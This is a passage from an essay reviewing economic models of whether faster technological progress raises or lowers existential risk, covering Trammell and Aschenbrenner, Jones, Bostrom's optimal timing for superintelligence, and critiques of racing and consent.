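Here Ȧ is the speed of progress, and 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level. Doubling the speed halves that time, and so halves the total risk at each level. If the world takes 100 years to get through a stretch with an average hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, X is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82 per cent. If it takes 50 years, X is 0.1 and the chance is 90 per cent. Faster progress may raise the yearly risk by bringing more dangerous technologies sooner, but the world also moves past them more quickly.

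In this model, stagnation makes long-term survival unlikely. If the risk stays at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Going back to an earlier level of technology would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

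All this helps only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero quickly enough. If it does not, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that a temporary acceleration then does not lower the chance of survival. But it can bring the catastrophe closer and so, as they acknowledge, shorten civilisation's life expectancy. To a longtermist, the difference between lasting a thousand years and a million matters a great deal, even if neither is permanent.

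They expect the hazard to fall because richer societies will pay more for safety. They describe a planner who decides each year how much consumption to give up, by banning risky processes or paying for protections such as pandemic detection. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and the planner accepts new dangers. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more. Risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality follows such a path as countries develop.

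Whether the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely depends on γ (gamma), a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the planner in the model eventually makes the world safe enough for humanity to have that chance. When γ is 1 or less, the planner keeps accepting enough danger that catastrophe eventually happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from economics. The planner does not need to be a longtermist, and in their simulation it discounts the future at 2 per cent a year.

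That simulation starts in 1949, and its hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. In it, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from today onward. A sudden ten-year advance in technology would raise this chance by 0.7 percentage points, and standing still for ten years would lower it by about the same amount. In a billion-year future, the extra danger from standing still would do several hundred thousand times as much harm as the lost time, which the break-even rule equates to a 1 in 100 million risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

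Harris explains that Thorstad objected to an early version of the model because it tied risk to consumption, when the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version ties risk directly to technology. In the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it speed and safety can conflict again.

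### When the change itself is dangerous

Superintelligent AI is mainly a transition risk, one that humanity incurs in moving to a new technology. Speed affects such risks differently from risks that accumulate over time. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post that presented Aschenbrenner's first draft, riceissa compares the problem to choosing whether to walk or run in the rain. Running keeps a person drier because less rain falls on them along the way. But if the drops hung motionless in the air, a runner would hit as many as a walker.

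Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk with a yearly hazard proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the years needed for the same progress, so it multiplies the cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed therefore leaves the cumulative risk unchanged if ζ is 1, doubles it if ζ is 2, and cuts it by about 29 per cent if ζ is one half.

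This result can change if a planner responds to danger. The threshold for ζ is still 1 until society begins giving up consumption for safety. After that, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below a higher threshold, which is 5 with the simulation's values. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula favours speed here because it lets one safety measure cover many dangerous experiments at once. That is true of testing wastewater for new diseases, but not of safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

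How much a halt to growth would reduce the risk depends on whether more of the risk comes from existing hazards or from future technologies. Trammell suggested in the forum discussion that most of today's risk comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. If the current risk were 1 per cent a century, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8 per cent. Ord's much higher estimate for this century comes mostly from technologies not yet built, which a halt would prevent for as long as it lasted.

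Suppose the world faces a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year for 100 years, after which the first superintelligent AI brings a one-off 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If all goes well, the AI then ends the other dangers. The chance of survival is

e^(−0.2) × 0.9 ≈ 74 per cent.

Doubling the pace brings the AI after 50 years. If the one-off risk stayed at 10 per cent, the chance of survival would rise to 81 per cent. But if developers in a hurry tested their systems less and the one-off risk rose to 20 per cent, it would fall to

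e^(−0.1) × 0.8 ≈ 72 per cent.

The faster and slower paths are equally safe if haste raises the one-off risk from AI to about 18.6 per cent. That figure assumes a long wait of a century, however, and the nearer AI is, the less state risk (risk that builds up over time) the world avoids by hurrying.

| Years until superintelligent AI at the normal pace | Years saved by doubling the pace | One-off risk at which doubling the pace stops being safer |
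|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18.6% |
| 20 | 10 | 11.8% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10.4% |

In the last row, even slightly less care would cancel the benefit of speed. Similarly, a ten-year pause during which humanity faced a risk of 0.2 per cent a year would have to cut the one-off risk from 10 to about 8.2 per cent to leave humanity no worse off.

Short timelines also weaken the argument from wealth. Alex HT, who answers many of riceissa's doubts in the same discussion, concedes that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-run safety benefits of growth may never materialise. With AI in mind, the post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the argument for speed probably fails if the peak of the risk curve is high enough.

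Protection may also fail to keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. The second factor represents policies and tools that improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero.

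Faster growth could plausibly make AI safety work lag behind work on unsafe AI. Riceissa cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AGI, and gains more from extra computing power. General economic growth provides more people and more computers, so on this view it would help the unsafe projects more.

### Rivalry

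Carl Shulman, quoted by another commenter in the same discussion, thinks the model leaves out the main problem. In the model, humanity chooses together how safe to be, weighing danger against consumption. If humanity really chose that way, Shulman argues, it would have no nuclear arsenals, it would have prepared for COVID-19 after the SARS outbreak, and no company or country would feel pressure to take risks with AI to stay ahead.

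In practice, even the largest country has only a small share of the world's people, so most of the benefit of its safety measures goes to others. Politicians care more about their own careers than about global risks. Governments also build dangerous technologies because they fear that a rival will conquer or overtake them, and they can fear this however rich they are. Shulman thinks that if the world solved these problems, it could have both very low risk and high consumption, but if it doesn't, getting richer is not the main way to make it safer.

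*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, describes a similar trap among companies. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race to build AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster once AGI arrives, depending on whether the market is above or below that size.

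Even if Shulman's objection is right, getting through a dangerous period faster still means less exposure to it. But without a planner who spends more on safety as people get richer, there is much less reason to expect the dangerous period to end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result, though they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. With AI, the failure might not have to last long, because a few years of racing could decide how the transition goes.

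### Speeding up protection first

The discussion so far has assumed that all technology advances at the same speed. Differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose, in the example with AI a century away, that the overall pace stays the same but better vaccines and other defences halve the yearly state risk. The chance of survival rises from 74 to 81 per cent, the same as if the world had doubled its overall pace without becoming less careful. If early safety research also halves the one-off risk from AI, the chance rises to 86 per cent.

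Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, explains in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) why markets are unlikely to produce this mix. A company that builds a more powerful system keeps much of the profit, and a government that does so gains an advantage over its rivals, but the benefits of better defences go largely to competitors, other countries and future generations. Leigh's remedies in biology include screening synthetic DNA orders to make dangerous pathogens harder to create, and investing in rapid diagnostics and adaptable vaccines.

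Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses the mathematician John von Neumann's view that humanity could do little except adapt to dangerous inventions. The paper suggests that even several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI could arrive soon.

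The two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart. Leigh notes that better biological modelling helps people design both vaccines and pathogens, and that faster DNA synthesis helps both medical researchers and terrorists. Ord adds that if advancing everything at once would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the other parts must be worse than advancing everything, a conclusion many advocates of progress would dislike. He thinks the argument could favour faster moral and institutional progress, and perhaps slower progress in science, technology and the economy.

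Differential development also avoids only part of the problem of rivalry. A country can pay for vaccines, secure laboratories and AI safety research without waiting for anyone else to agree. But to hold back its most dangerous projects, it still needs either an agreement with its rivals or a lead large enough to stay ahead after losing some of it.

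## What the trade-off looks like for people alive now

The impersonal case for delay depends almost entirely on future lives. On a person-affecting view, nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the choice between speed and safety depends on what happens to the eight billion people alive now. Nearly all of them will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously.

Bostrom considered the person-affecting utilitarian position in the last part of his 2003 paper. If nobody alive today will live to see humanity settle space, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each person. Bostrom thought this would be a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian should then treat existential risk as very important, but not as more important than everything else.

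However, a breakthrough in life extension might allow some people to live long enough to enjoy that future. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent, because technological forecasts have such a poor record. If extra centuries of healthy life remain valuable, even a small chance of them is worth a great deal. Extinction would destroy that chance, but so would dying of old age before the technology arrived, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the two risks against each other.

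### How much risk extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. (The figures below come from this working paper, a later version of which appeared in a journal as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*.) In the simplest model, society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, a number Jones admits is made up.

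Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile until

v = growth rate / yearly risk = 10% / 1% = 10.

In the United States, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. It rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

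When γ is 1 (log utility), v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 once consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 once consumption is 57 per cent higher. That takes four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the target for v would be 5, which is below Americans' current value of 6, so they should not run the AI at all.

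Population size and the discount rate cancel out in this model because every generation shares equally in the wealth and the risk. Caution therefore depends mostly on how much extra wealth benefits people who are already fairly rich, not on counting future people. Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so they would accept a higher risk.

Jones also considers a one-off risk in return for a singularity, which here means infinite consumption straight away. With γ at 2, a year of life at today's consumption has a utility of 6, and a year of infinite consumption has a utility of 7. Infinite wealth therefore adds only a seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would provide half of that gain anyway, once Jones discounts later years. The highest acceptable risk is

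1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or about 7 per cent.

Longer lives would raise the acceptable risk much more than extra consumption would. If AI also halved the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years and the acceptable risk would rise to about 30 per cent. This is because each extra year of good life adds as much as the year before it, while extra consumption soon stops adding much to a year of life.

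| What AI provides (γ = 2) | Highest acceptable risk if death rates stay the same | If death rates halve |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Infinite consumption, with less discounting | 3.1% | 91.2% |

In the last row, less discounting lowers the threshold if AI provides only wealth, but raises it if AI also halves death rates. In the first case, the main benefit is that people get rich sooner. Their descendants would have become rich anyway, and the more those descendants count, the more there is to lose from extinction. In the second case, every later generation also lives longer, and that benefit grows as the future counts for more. Halving death rates also makes the population grow faster for ever in Jones's model, though a version with a fixed number of births still gives a threshold of 50 per cent when life expectancy doubles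 and there is no discounting.

This apparent longtermist argument for taking enormous risks holds only if society must use AI now or never. If AI could extend lives by the same amount ten years later at a lower risk, later generations would lose very little from the delay, and the break-even rule would apply again. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while safety research can still reduce the risk.

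The simple model also overstates what is lost by switching AI off, because it assumes all growth then stops. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, lets ordinary growth continue at 2 per cent a year. When γ is just above 1, this shortens the best period for running the AI from 37 years to 15, which lowers the accepted risk from about 31 per cent to 14 per cent. When γ is 2, running the AI is no longer worthwhile.

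Tom Houlden also models a pause during which safety research reduces the risk. The original results suggested that pausing was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either extra wealth kept much of its value or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had mistakenly chosen the best pause among similar options rather than the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in more cases.

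### Paying for safety

A society can also reduce the risk by spending money instead of waiting. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

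How much society should spend depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's main example, AI poses a 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. Jones varies the assumptions widely and finds that at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, or about $850 per American, is justified in most scenarios. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

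These results give no weight to future generations and assume a lower risk than the 5 per cent median in the survey of AI researchers. The weak point is how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured. Growiec and Prettner (2025), whose work Jones cites, review research on AI and existential risk, much of it from outside economics, and develop a framework for weighing AI's benefits against the risk of catastrophe.

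Someone who cares only about people alive now can have strong reasons to fund safety research and still oppose a long pause. Higher taxes for the research would make people slightly poorer, but a pause might delay cures, and some people could die before they arrived.

### From launching now to a short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out what that second cost implies. He compares AI development to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die.

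The first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

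(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

That figure is not the risk Bostrom thinks people should take, because they could also wait for safety research to reduce it. In the next model, the yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

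(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Bostrom assumes that people have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year before AI is launched, which gives them an average of 40 more years. If research cuts the extinction risk from AI by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile only while that risk is above about 19 per cent. A world that starts with a 20 per cent risk should wait eight months, and one that starts at 5 per cent should launch immediately.

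If only people alive now count, a long pause is very hard to justify. About 22 per cent of them would die during a ten-year pause, so even a pause that removed all the risk from AI would be worthwhile only if that risk started above about 21 per cent. On the impersonal view, with a billion-year future, reducing the risk by 1 in 100 million would be enough to justify the same pause.

Other assumptions change the best waiting time. The figures below come from Bostrom's tables, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. In every row, research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year.

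| Assumption added | Starting risk of 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: only life expectancy matters | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of waiting | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after superintelligence | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Extra years add less value in a longer life | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

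Discounting favours waiting at first, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. It also lowers the threshold for launching now rather than never from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. The last row allows for risk aversion. Bostrom notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, so a thousandth year should count for less than a fiftieth.

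The final step is to drop the assumption that safety research advances at a constant speed. Once AGI exists, researchers can test it directly and use its abilities in their own work, whereas before then they can study only its predecessors. Bostrom supposes that the risk then falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for the following year, after which progress slows. Under these assumptions, the risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months.

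A pause is therefore most valuable just after developers reach AGI and before they deploy it widely. If AGI is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year until then, the best pause is about nine months for a starting risk of 20 per cent and 16 months for a starting risk of 50 per cent. Bostrom argues that if society could also choose when to reach AGI, it would often do best to get there sooner and then pause.

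Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work and warns that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. A pause might come too early, push development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom says any lead is currently only a few months, so it might run out before a 16-month pause was over.

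### Who gains from haste

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.8 per cent of the world's population, but the model uses 2.5 per cent. It gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age, so Bostrom needs the higher rate to make the average remaining life 40 years. In reality, most people are fairly young and will die decades from now.

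With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, the risk threshold for launching falls from about 19 to 6 per cent. A world that starts with a 20 per cent risk should then wait about ten years instead of eight months. A ten-year pause that removed all the risk would be worthwhile if the risk started above about 7 per cent. The 97 per cent figure does not change, because it depends only on the average number of years left.

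The best time to launch also varies greatly between people. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide, so under the formula they should accept no risk. To live longer, they should wait as long as they stay young and research keeps reducing the risk. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying this year should accept a risk of almost 50 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

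The argument for launching can hold even if life extension is modest or unlikely. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching now would be better than never launching as long as the extinction risk was below 33 per cent. If there were a 10 per cent chance of gaining 1,400 years and otherwise no gain, the limit would be 77 per cent. But these figures assume that life-extending treatments reach everyone and that only superintelligence can provide them.

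Better medicine could arrive without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of more limited AI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then be less dangerous for them than waiting ten years is now. In the models with a late pause, a steep fall in death rates lengthens the pause only moderately if future years are discounted at 3 per cent annually, but can lengthen it a great deal at half that rate. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious omission because even a moderate chance of one would make waiting safer for most people under 50.

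### What people want, and whether they agreed

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that the model leaves out much of what people care about. Bostrom does consider love for family and friends, and finds that it roughly cancels out, because older people would wait for the sake of their grandchildren while younger people would hurry for the sake of their parents. But this calculation counts only people who already exist, and Häggström cares about future generations too. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000.

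Bostrom mentions in a footnote that people may have such preferences. How much they matter depends on how people weigh them against extra years of life. If everyone would give up their remaining 40 years to guarantee humanity's survival, counting that survival as worth another 40 years to each person lowers the 97 per cent threshold only to 94 per cent, because 1,400 years is so much longer. Concern for humanity makes a large difference only if people value its survival at many centuries of their own lives, or refuse to trade one for the other. Häggström's guess about how people would answer suggests that many would refuse. But voters and governments do little for distant generations even when it would be cheap.

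In the model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is also exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of humanity, because each person's chance of dying is the same. This is true of Jones's model too, though Jones notes that many people feel that extinction is worse, which would justify more caution. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that x could stand for the expected share of the population killed. Under the first calculation, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity would then be worthwhile if the survivors could expect to live for 1,400 years.

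The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Häggström grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A pause would also impose a risk on people who had not agreed to it, including patients who might die because a cure was delayed. But a majority that came to regret a pause could end it, whereas extinction would be irreversible.
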